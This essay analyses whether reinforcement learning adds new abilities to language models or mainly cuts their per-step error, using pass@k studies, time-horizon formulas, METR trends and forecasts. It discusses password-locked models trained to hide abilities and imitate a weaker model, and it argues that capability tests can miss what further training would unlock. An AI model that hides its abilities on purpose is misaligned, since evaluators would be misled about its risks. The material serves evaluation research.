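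Some of those differences are due to luck. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail 8,192 times in a row about 37% of the time. But luck doesn't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one. This comparison therefore supports a weaker form of version B on short problems, in which RL adds few solvable questions and loses more than it adds. The starting model had been distilled from a stronger one, so the result doesn't directly show what pretraining alone provides.

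Whether even the weaker form holds depends on the test. Wu and colleagues found that Skywork-OR1-7B, another RL-trained model, gained 26 questions and lost 86 overall. Wen and colleagues tested Skywork-OR1 on a recent version of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and found that it stayed ahead of its starting model when both were given many attempts. The difference came entirely from medium and hard problems. Wu and colleagues also ran RL on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 256 attempts per question, the trained model gained more questions than it lost on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but lost more than it gained on four other benchmarks.

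Long tasks break version B much more easily, as the two bug-fixing agents showed. The longest task that an agent has an even chance of completing at least once in k attempts is, for large k,

$$H_k \approx \frac{\ln k + 0.37}{-\ln p},$$

where p is its accuracy per step and it never repairs a mistake. For an agent with a 10% error per step, that comes to about 56 steps with 256 attempts, 69 with 1,024, and only 135 with a million. An agent with a 1% error reaches 69 steps in a single attempt. So once RL has cut the error by a little more than a factor of ten, the trained agent can do in one attempt what its base model can't do in 1,024, whether or not it learned anything new.

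Version B is also expensive to test on such tasks. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, the average run cost $10.80 and took 89 minutes. At those rates, 1,024 attempts at one task would cost about $11,000 and take nine weeks if run one after another.

### From attempts to steps

Suppose RL produces an agent that regularly finishes 300-step repairs, and its base model never finishes one in 1,024 attempts. Someone who believes version B has to admit that RL exceeded the ceiling. A defender of the argument would reply that the base model could already do every step, but that reply gives up version B and defends version C.

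That is a good answer to anyone who infers from the finished repair that RL must have taught the agent a new kind of step. It doesn't rescue version B, and most of the published evidence for a ceiling is about version B. The pass@k results support version C for problems the base model solved, since a model that completes a sound solution must be able to do every step in it. But they provide no evidence about steps that only longer tasks require.

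Under version C, the horizon grows without limit as the fatal error per step approaches zero. With a fatal error of one in a million per step, the horizon is about 693,000 steps. Version C can still be true at that length, because the agent needed no new kind of step.

Training may be unable to remove some errors, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions from users. The horizon would then stop growing once only those errors remained. But version C doesn't include an estimate of how common they are, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether agents will stall at a day's work or manage a year's.

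### How small can a step be?

Version C also becomes empty if a step can be as small as typing one character. Every bug fix, proof and operating system is a string of characters, and the base model can type each character. Every skill would then consist of steps the model already has, and nothing it learned could count as new.

This would also apply to other kinds of training. Pretraining a network on computer code would add nothing if the network could already spell. Distillation would add nothing either, although Yue and colleagues think that, unlike RL, it brings in new reasoning patterns.

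The argument has the same absurd consequence for Go. Wen and colleagues remark in passing that every action in Go is valid once the simulator is set up correctly. A beginner can already make the only kind of move a champion makes, which is to put a stone on an open point. A program that goes from random play to beating the best humans has therefore added no new kind of step, yet Yue and colleagues cite Go as an example of RL discovering new strategies.

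Someone could try to save the small-step version by requiring that the base model give the right token a reasonable probability, not just a positive one. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how likely the RL-trained model's top choice had been under the base model at positions where RL had substantially changed the predictions. With DAPO, an RL algorithm, only about 5% of those tokens had a base probability below 1%. With a different training recipe, almost none did.

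This result could easily have been different, so it is evidence that RL mostly selects among tokens to which the base model already gave a non-negligible probability. But it hardly limits which whole solutions RL could teach the model to produce. If a solution depends on 20 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of 1%, it will produce all 20 about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

### Larger steps, listed in advance

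To give the pretraining ceiling content, researchers have to make the steps larger and list them before RL starts. Without a list, anyone can explain away a new ability by cutting it into pieces until the base model can do each one.

A test also needs a definition of "can do". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks using two thresholds for the probability of success. Below a very small number, ε, the model practically never succeeds, and above a larger number, δ, it succeeds reliably. If we apply these thresholds to steps, version C means that RL never moves a listed kind of step from below ε to above δ. The paper treats ε as approaching zero, but an experiment needs an actual number. If ε is 1%, 300 failures in a row from the same correct state would show with 95% confidence that the base model's success rate there is below ε.

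Making steps larger creates a problem, because slips add up inside each step. A model that goes wrong at 10% of actions completes a sequence of 43 actions slightly more than 1% of the time and a sequence of 44 slightly less. If a step contains 44 actions, the model therefore lacks the step by this test, even though it can do every action in it. Version C becomes version B when the whole task is one step, and version A when each step is a single token and there is no threshold.

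Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. This happens when two requests arrive at almost the same moment and each checks whether the order has been paid before the other has recorded its payment. An agent has to find the code responsible, write a test that reproduces the double charge, make the second request wait for the first, and confirm that nothing else broke. Suppose this takes about 30 actions.

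| Size of a step | Steps in the repair | What version C rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Typing one character | Thousands | Nothing |
| One action, such as writing a test that sends two requests at once | About 30 | RL teaches the agent an action that its base model almost never gets right from the same state |
| One phase, such as finding the responsible code | 3 or 4 | RL teaches the agent a phase that its base model almost never completes |

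With single characters, version C would survive any result, including an agent that rewrote the shop's entire software without a mistake.

If each step is a single action, an experiment could show version C to be false. Suppose researchers show the base model the right file and ask for a test that reproduces the double charge. If all 300 of its tests send the two requests one after the other, the model lacks the step of sending them at the same time, and version C implies that RL won't add it. If the RL-trained agent then usually sends them together, version C is false for this list of steps. If the base model had already sent them together in 90 of its 300 tests, RL would only have made a known step more common.

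If each step is a whole phase, version C rules out more, but improved reliability alone could refute it. *CodeScout* (2026) treats finding the responsible code as a separate first step, in which an agent reads a description of the problem and identifies the relevant files, classes and functions. The paper looks for a good way to train this step with RL. The step is a useful test case because people defined it for reasons unrelated to protecting a ceiling claim. In a small codebase, the search might take 12 actions, and a base model with a 10% error rate per action would succeed 28% of the time. In a large one, it might take 50 actions, and the same model would succeed 0.5% of the time. RL could then appear to create the ability to search large codebases when it had only lowered the error rate per action.

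Single actions are therefore the best size of the three for this argument, though they take a lot of work to list. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* offers a shortcut because it already divides each task into subtasks that a program can check, to give partial credit. Researchers could start a base model from a correct state before each subtask and see which ones it never completes. Some of those subtasks may be long enough to have the same problem as phases.

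### What version C still excludes

Version C rules out success on any task that requires a missing skill. Suppose the shop uses a payment system whose commands appear nowhere in the pretraining data, the prompt or any document the agent can open. Version C implies that the agent will keep failing at repairs that need those commands, no matter how reliable RL makes it at everything else. The earlier calculation on voting showed that even a small share of missing skills limits the horizon, however rare slips become.

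To refute version C, researchers would need to name a kind of step before training and show that the base model fails at it from correct states, under several prompts, including some with worked examples. They would then have to train the model only on its own attempts and show that it now usually gets the step right. A teacher's solutions might supply the skill, so the gain that Cai and colleagues achieved with a teacher's help doesn't count against version C.

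The merged steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed in their artificial language nearly refute version C. If a merged step counts as a new kind of step, version C is false as a universal claim and can only be a claim about how often RL produces new kinds of steps in practice. A defender could reply that a merged step only combines two old ones, but the same reasoning would reduce every skill to typing characters.

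### Measuring what it costs to bring an ability out

Some researchers avoid the problem of step size by asking how much training it takes to bring out an ability. A model that can type every character but can't fix bugs would need an enormous amount of training before it could fix them, so by this measure it didn't already have that ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) starts from an informal definition, under which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't.

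Their experiments then measured how many examples it took to bring out abilities the researchers knew the models had. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

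Training on rewards was less dependable. One method generated 640 attempts per round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts in total. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the model was imitating a weak model so poor that good solutions rarely appeared. RL can therefore fail to bring out an ability that the model certainly has. When it succeeds, the same ability may take one example or thousands of attempts to bring out, depending on the method, so a definition based on the amount of training needed must also specify the method.

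Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to elicit than the ones they hid deliberately. In a small-scale check, models trained with the password lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it through later fine-tuning. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared elicitation techniques on models with similar hidden abilities. They note that people have sometimes elicited an ability long after a model's release, so the resources used by the most efficient method known today are only an upper limit on what is needed.

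*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a network's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that definition, an ability that a single training example would unlock is absent if no prompt or steering unlocks it. Almost everything RL adds that prompting and steering can't bring out would then count as new, which settles the dispute by definition.

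Other work measures how much training has to change a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that have to be trained. The models in this debate have billions of them. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took between thousands and tens of thousands.

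Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits of information instead. Let ℓᵢ be the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to training example i, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. A good prediction makes this number small. Let L be the average for new examples once training is over. The information that the model has absorbed from n examples is

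$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Suppose two models start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.1. One stays at 2 bits for five examples and then suddenly drops to 0.1, so it has absorbed 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples and absorbs about 9,500 bits. The first pattern looks like elicitation and the second like teaching, even though the scores before and after are identical. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases a few bits from one example.

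The measure is designed for training on correct answers and doesn't transfer easily to RL. A 0/1 reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but this doesn't show that RL can only elicit existing abilities, because training with a lot of computation can produce considerable skill from little information. For example, a program that learns Go only from wins and losses also gets at most about one bit per game, and it ends up with strategies it didn't have at the start.

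Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task using that model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. No one can compute this length exactly, so they searched for short programs. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a paragraph of text, raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6%.

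Unlike version A, this measure reflects what pretraining contributes. The best program they found for a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, reached 67.6% after pretraining and 1.1% with random weights. They conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach.

One of their results only partly fits that conclusion. The best score they could get from another pretrained model, SmolLM3, was 58.4%, with a program of about six gigabytes. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly raised the score. Post-training had shortened the program needed, but it had also raised the best score they could get by 24 points. The post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

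Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. A one-line prompt that takes a year to discover still counts as short, and so would a small change to a model's parameters that only a huge RL run could find. For a dispute about RL, the number of attempts or the amount of computation needed to find the program is probably the more relevant measure.

The amount of practice required distinguishes cases that version C treats alike. Suppose that halving an agent's error rate takes 1,000 examples of the error, whatever the current rate. At a 1% error rate per step, the agent needs 100,000 steps of practice to make 1,000 errors. The next halving takes 200,000 steps and the one after that 400,000, because the errors keep getting rarer. A million steps is enough for three halvings, which lengthen the horizon from 69 steps to about 550, but not for a fourth. Version C counts all four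 as elicitation. If elicitation includes only what a million steps of practice can bring out, the first three halvings still count, but the fourth is teaching.

A limit of a million is arbitrary, as any other limit would be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff for their own measure, so they report the whole curve of program length against performance.

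## What can a forecaster predict from it?

On its own, the argument gives a forecaster no dates. The horizon formula converts an error rate into a task length, but it leaves open how fast the error falls as developers add compute and data, where it stops falling, and which skills a model lacks altogether. One simple way to include all of this is to split the fatal error per step into a part that training removes and a part that it doesn't:

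$$H_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{m + a\,C^{-1/\gamma}}.$$

Here C is the amount of training, and a is the removable error when C is 1. Halving the removable error takes 2^γ times as much training. The floor, m, includes errors on steps that need a missing skill and errors that no training prevents. The formula is only an illustration and has not been established as a law.

A floor on the error rate is hard to detect in advance. Suppose an agent makes errors at 1% of steps, a tenth of those errors can't be removed, and the rest halve every period. The table compares its 50% horizon, in steps, with that of an agent whose errors can all be removed.

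| Periods of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 69 | 138 | 277 | 554 | 1,109 |
| Floor of 0.1% | 69 | 126 | 213 | 326 | 443 |

The horizon of the agent with the floor can never exceed 693 steps, but it is only 9% shorter than the other agent's after one period and 23% shorter after two. Someone extrapolating from those early periods would need very precise measurements to detect the floor.

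### The trend as a fall in error

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at 60 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. If the chance of failing is the same in each minute of a task, it equals 1 − 2^(−1/T), where T is the horizon in minutes. By that formula, this chance fell from about 1.15% per minute to 0.10% in a year.

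One of the two estimates was made before the March 2026 correction and the other after it. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so this mismatch can distort a twelvefold difference only slightly.

Sampling error matters more. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The error per minute would be 0.23% at the low end and 0.02% at the high end, so it may have fallen by a factor of anywhere from five to more than sixty.

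A constant hazard is also the wrong model for METR's data. If the hazard falls during each run, with the shape parameter of 0.6 that Hamilton estimated, making the horizon 12 times longer requires cutting the hazard at each point of the task by only a factor of 4.4.

Minutes of human work are also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like a tenfold cut in the error per minute. The rise from one hour to twelve is above the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably reflects more real improvement than a twelvefold rise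 earlier in the record.

A forecaster can't attribute the whole fall to RL, because the base models, the software around them and the amount of reasoning they did before acting also changed between the two releases. METR's record shows the combined effect of all these changes, but the argument depends on the effect of RL on one base model.

### A week of work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour week is the 50% horizon, the error under constant hazard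 is about 0.03% per minute. Doubling every 3.6 months makes the horizon ten times longer each year.

From May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The newest models failed relatively few of those tasks, and an error rate is hard to estimate from a handful of errors. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which should make the measurements more reliable. But timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, and errors in the human times cause errors in the estimated horizon.

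The new figures at least weigh against a low ceiling on the horizon for this kind of task. If errors that no training removes had caused even a 0.1% chance of failure each minute, the horizon could not have passed about 12 hours.

### Learning from the final result

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never corrects a mistake finishes a 70-step task about half the time and a 700-step task about once in 1,100 runs. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the developer has to run about 800,000 steps per success on the 700-step task, compared with about 140 on the 70-step task. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so the agent finishes a 1,400-step task about once in 1.3 million runs.

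RL needs successes to reinforce, so this could stop the trend. A theoretical result in *h1* explains how training can avoid the problem. In its model, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. The number of attempts needed per update therefore grows exponentially with H when training directly on tasks of H steps.

Now suppose that training starts with one-step tasks and adds a step only when the model has mastered the current length. By the time it practices step k, it usually reaches step k with everything correct, so success there depends mostly on the new step. To finish H steps with probability c, the model must get its error at each step below roughly

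$$\varepsilon = \frac{-\ln c}{H},$$

and the number of attempts needed per update grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is proportional to H. The total cost is then polynomial in H instead of exponential, provided that the model doesn't forget earlier lengths and that its rate of learning doesn't collapse as it nears mastery. Rewarding every correct step separately would save about as much, but someone would have to check every step.

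For a 50% chance at 700 steps, 1/ε is about 1,000, close to the 1,100 runs that direct training needs for one success. At 1,400 steps, 1/ε is about 2,000, while direct training needs 1.3 million runs. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these numbers show only how the two quantities grow. They suggest that training on rising lengths matters little for tasks the model can almost do, but enormously for tasks far beyond its horizon.

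*h1* shows the same process on a small scale. Training on chains of up to four math problems raised success on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.2% before the model had trained on any five-problem chains. If all of these chains were equally hard, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from 44% to 79%, so the model could learn from many more of them.

However, the theorem assumes premise 1, that the model starts with some chance of getting every step right and of combining the steps. If the model has no chance of getting one step right, training gets stuck at the length where that step is needed, however gradually the tasks get longer. The theorem describes how much training it takes to remove errors, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which skills are missing.

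Training on tasks of rising length also requires tasks of every length with results that a program can check. *h1* made them by chaining school problems, but nobody can make a month-long software project by chaining short ones at random. *h1* therefore also tested training with fewer long chains and more short ones. A mild shift toward short chains gave about the same accuracy as an even mixture but took more training compute. Developers with too few long tasks can therefore use extra compute to make up for some of the shortage.

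### How the cost grows with length

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much RL a model needs as problems get longer. Each of their artificial logic problems lists facts, rules such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and four possible conclusions, exactly one of which follows. A problem's depth, D, is the number of layers of inference in its proof. For each depth, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B (with thinking mode off) and counted the RL updates it took to reach 90% accuracy on new problems.

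The number of training updates, T, grew with depth, D, as a power law, T ∝ D^γ, which fitted better than an exponential in every version of the task. The exponent γ depended on the logic the task used. It was 1.05 with only "if–then" rules, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of updates. It rose to 2.60 when "and", "not", "or" and "for all" were added, so doubling the depth required about six times as many updates.

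The argument lacks numbers like these exponents. To keep 90% accuracy while the depth doubles, a model has to roughly halve its error per layer. With these exponents, ten times as many updates would cut that error by a factor of about 9 in the simplest logic and 2.4 in the richest. For the horizon to grow tenfold every year through RL alone, the number of updates would have to grow about 11-fold a year in the simplest logic and 400-fold in the richest.

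The order of training also mattered. In the version with "if–then" and "and", γ was 1.33 when the depth rose gradually, 1.70 when the model saw all depths mixed together, and 2.36 when it saw only the deepest problems. Going ten times deeper would therefore take about 21, 50 and 230 times as many updates, respectively. This agrees with *h1* that raising lengths gradually helps, but even training on only the deepest problems did not require the exponential growth in training that its theory predicts. One reason may be that a model choosing among four answers is right by luck a quarter of the time, so it always gets some reward.

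Real tasks may scale worse. The count of updates leaves out how much compute each one takes, and an update on deeper problems probably takes more because the model writes longer answers. The tested depths were also at most a few dozen layers. Training at one depth helped at greater ones, but the two models trained on the deepest problems in the richest logic, at 12 and 14 layers, fell to the level of guessing at about three times their training depth.

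A related experiment did find a limit. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. They used worked answers instead of RL and gradually raised the lookahead, which is how many steps ahead a model must search to tell the right next step from a wrong one. Progress slowed as training continued, and the fitted curves level off at a lookahead of 51 steps for a model with 410 million parameters, 82 for one with 1.4 billion and 235 for one with 2.8 billion. All three models came from the Pythia family and had the same pretraining data, so the differences come mainly from size.

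Pretraining mattered too. With the same training compute, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lookahead of 63 when it started from its pretrained weights and 23 when it started from random weights.

The two results don't conflict, because a model that can write out its search doesn't have to fit all of it into one pass through the network. Huang and colleagues' limits apply to how well a model can choose a step without writing out a search. An agent that chooses badly this way can still succeed by exploring and backtracking, but it needs extra steps and has extra chances to go wrong. This means the floor can depend on the base model even when training is the same.

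### What RL has cost in practice

Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two ways of using more compute: training longer with RL, and letting the finished model reason for longer. It draws on charts that OpenAI published for its own reasoning models. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times as much reasoning typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. By Ord's reading of the charts, the same gain takes 10,000 times as much RL.

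A rough conversion puts this on the same scale as the logic problems. If every AIME problem took the same number of equally risky steps, a rise from 20% to 80% would mean that the error per step fell by a factor of ln 0.2/ln 0.8, or 7.2. Doubling the horizon would then take about 25 times as much RL compute. Ord's figures for the models o1 and o3, which together went from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, imply about 15 times as much per doubling. Both numbers are crude, since competition problems differ in difficulty and often depend on finding an idea, but they suggest that RL needs far more compute per doubling than Wang and colleagues' exponents do.

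Ord argues that RL has nonetheless delivered good gains for little extra compute, because it started from almost nothing. If RL first used 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025. In the later paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two, after which RL will no longer offer gains for little extra compute.

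He also found that RL's largest contribution was indirect. When Anthropic went from a model without long reasoning to one with it, RL improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but the larger gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. A forecast of horizons therefore has to include how much developers and users will pay for each run, which the argument about per-step error omits.

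A year later, horizons on checkable software tasks were still doubling every few months. This is compatible with Ord's prediction that further gains would get more expensive rather than stop. But it is a reason not to forecast horizons from his exchange rate alone, because developers also improve their base models and training methods. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

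METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Readers have to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### Three forecasts

People who accept that RL mostly makes models more reliable can still expect very different futures.

On one view, horizons depend on the amount of relevant training data in each domain. This fits Sourbut's model, in which longer horizons come from covering more of a pool of subtasks. Programs can generate unlimited practice in programming and mathematics, but the practice uses compute, and spending on compute can't keep growing at its recent pace. Suppose the tenfold yearly increase in horizon came from a tenfold yearly increase in practice. If practice grows only fourfold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises from 3.6 months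 to 6. If practice grows 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time rises to about 20 months.

A more skeptical view is that RL can only improve behavior close to what a model already tends to do. Good solutions to very hard problems are too rare to sample, and training on gradually longer problems only delays the point where the model can no longer keep track of everything relevant to the task. Supporters of this view therefore expect progress to plateau at some task length. The usual reply is that even tiny models solve some competition problems given thousands of attempts, so training on problems that gradually get harder might extend a model's abilities very far.

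The third forecast extends premise 3 by assuming that the error per step will keep halving at a steady rate, so no particular task length is a barrier. The horizon formula gives no reason to expect steady halving, so the assumption has to come from the trend that this view is supposed to explain.

The table lists what each view implies for three cases. These are inferences, and not every supporter of a view has made all of them.

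| View | More RL on the same base model | The same RL on a better base model | A domain without automatic checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons follow domain data | Gains where RL adds practice on new subtasks, at a rising cost | Gains in the domains that the new pretraining data covers better | Short horizons until developers collect examples |
| RL works only near existing habits | Gains at first, then a plateau | A plateau at a greater length | Little beyond what the base model brings |
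| Compounding sustains the trend | Steady doubling while the error keeps halving | A longer horizon, because the error starts lower | Growth only if reliability carries over from other domains |

The first case would be the clearest test, but there is little public evidence. Wang and colleagues found no plateau within the depths they trained on, which counts against the skeptical view for problems where the steps are familiar and the lengths rise gradually. Their models could also solve some problems deeper than those they had trained on, so the next stage of training had some successes to reinforce. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, however, more RL on a fixed set of problems produced no new solutions. These results can both be right if how far a base model gets depends more on the supply of suitable problems than on the amount of RL. Ord notes that companies keep the training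 curves of the largest models confidential.

All three views imply that a better base model helps, so Huang and colleagues' results don't distinguish between them, but they do give evidence of how much it helps. Doubling a model from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters nearly tripled its limit. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra training would have taken the smaller model that far. A forecaster who tracks only RL spending would miss gains that come from a larger base model.

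### Work that no program can check

There is some evidence from domains without automatic checking, where the views differ most. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gains continued on tasks with checkable answers, where RL is easiest to apply.

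That favors the data view over the hope that reliability carries over. But it doesn't show what the model lacks. A model that designs a useless evaluation may lack judgment in the strict sense, meaning that no number of attempts would produce a good design. Or it may occasionally produce a good design but be unable to recognize it. In that case, human graders could supply the reward that a program can't, though they would cost more.

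The gap is clearer for tasks that require using a computer by sight, where METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. If the chance of error per minute is constant throughout a task, models make 40 to 100 times as many errors per minute on these tasks. METR also found that horizons in other domains were growing exponentially from different starting levels. A large gap now may not be permanent, but most of those domains had answers that someone could score, so the trend may not hold where answers are hard to score.

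Models do worse on real work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure is close to the 80% horizon that METR's benchmark gave for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

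Part of the gap comes from whom METR times. It uses skilled people who are new to the material, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full factor of ten would leave gaps of about four and three. Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is harder to explain by differences in human speed, since a constant difference wouldn't change the growth rate. But the record covers only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve.

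If the pattern holds, a forecaster should use separate error rates for checkable and uncheckable work. The compounding argument could then help predict the longest clean programming task an agent can finish, but be of little use for predicting when it can run a research project. A project that alternates between coding and judgment succeeds only if both go right, so the agent's horizon on such a project depends mostly on whichever has the higher error rate.

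### What a capability test can miss

Companies and governments use capability tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If RL mostly brings out what a model can already do, a short horizon on these tests is weak evidence that the model will stay limited, because more training could lengthen that horizon without teaching the model anything new.

Before testing a model, METR tries to bring out its abilities on a small separate set of tasks by choosing the software that runs the agent and fixing failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. This process guards against a badly configured test, but it doesn't include further RL on the model.

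The agent that makes a fatal error at 1% of steps would have a 99.5% chance of failing all six runs of a dangerous 700-step task. If RL then cut its error rate to 0.1% per step, it would succeed in about half of its runs. The test result would have been accurate for the model as tested, but badly misleading about what the same model could do after more training. The risk is greatest for models with published weights, since anyone with enough compute can continue the training and no one can recall the model.

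Testers could allow for this with a margin. If they want special safeguards for any model with an 8-hour horizon and believe later training could cut the fatal error to a quarter, they should apply the safeguards at 2 hours. The margin is hard to choose because it depends on the same unknown quantities as the forecasts. Testers could also train a copy of the model on the dangerous kind of task before measuring it. That gives a better lower bound but not a guarantee, because Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on rewards sometimes failed to recover abilities they knew a model had.

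Testing a model on each step, as described earlier, would give firmer reassurance than testing it on whole tasks, because a model that can't do one necessary step will fail however reliable it is at the others. If the model can do every step at least some of the time, testers should assume that training could teach it to complete the whole task. Even if it can't do one of the steps, it could still complete the task if a person or tool did that step for it.

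METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. A measured horizon can therefore overstate what a model can do in office work now and understate what it could do at a well-defined task after more RL. Regulators can't assume that the two errors cancel, because many of the most worrying tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, have a result that a program can check.
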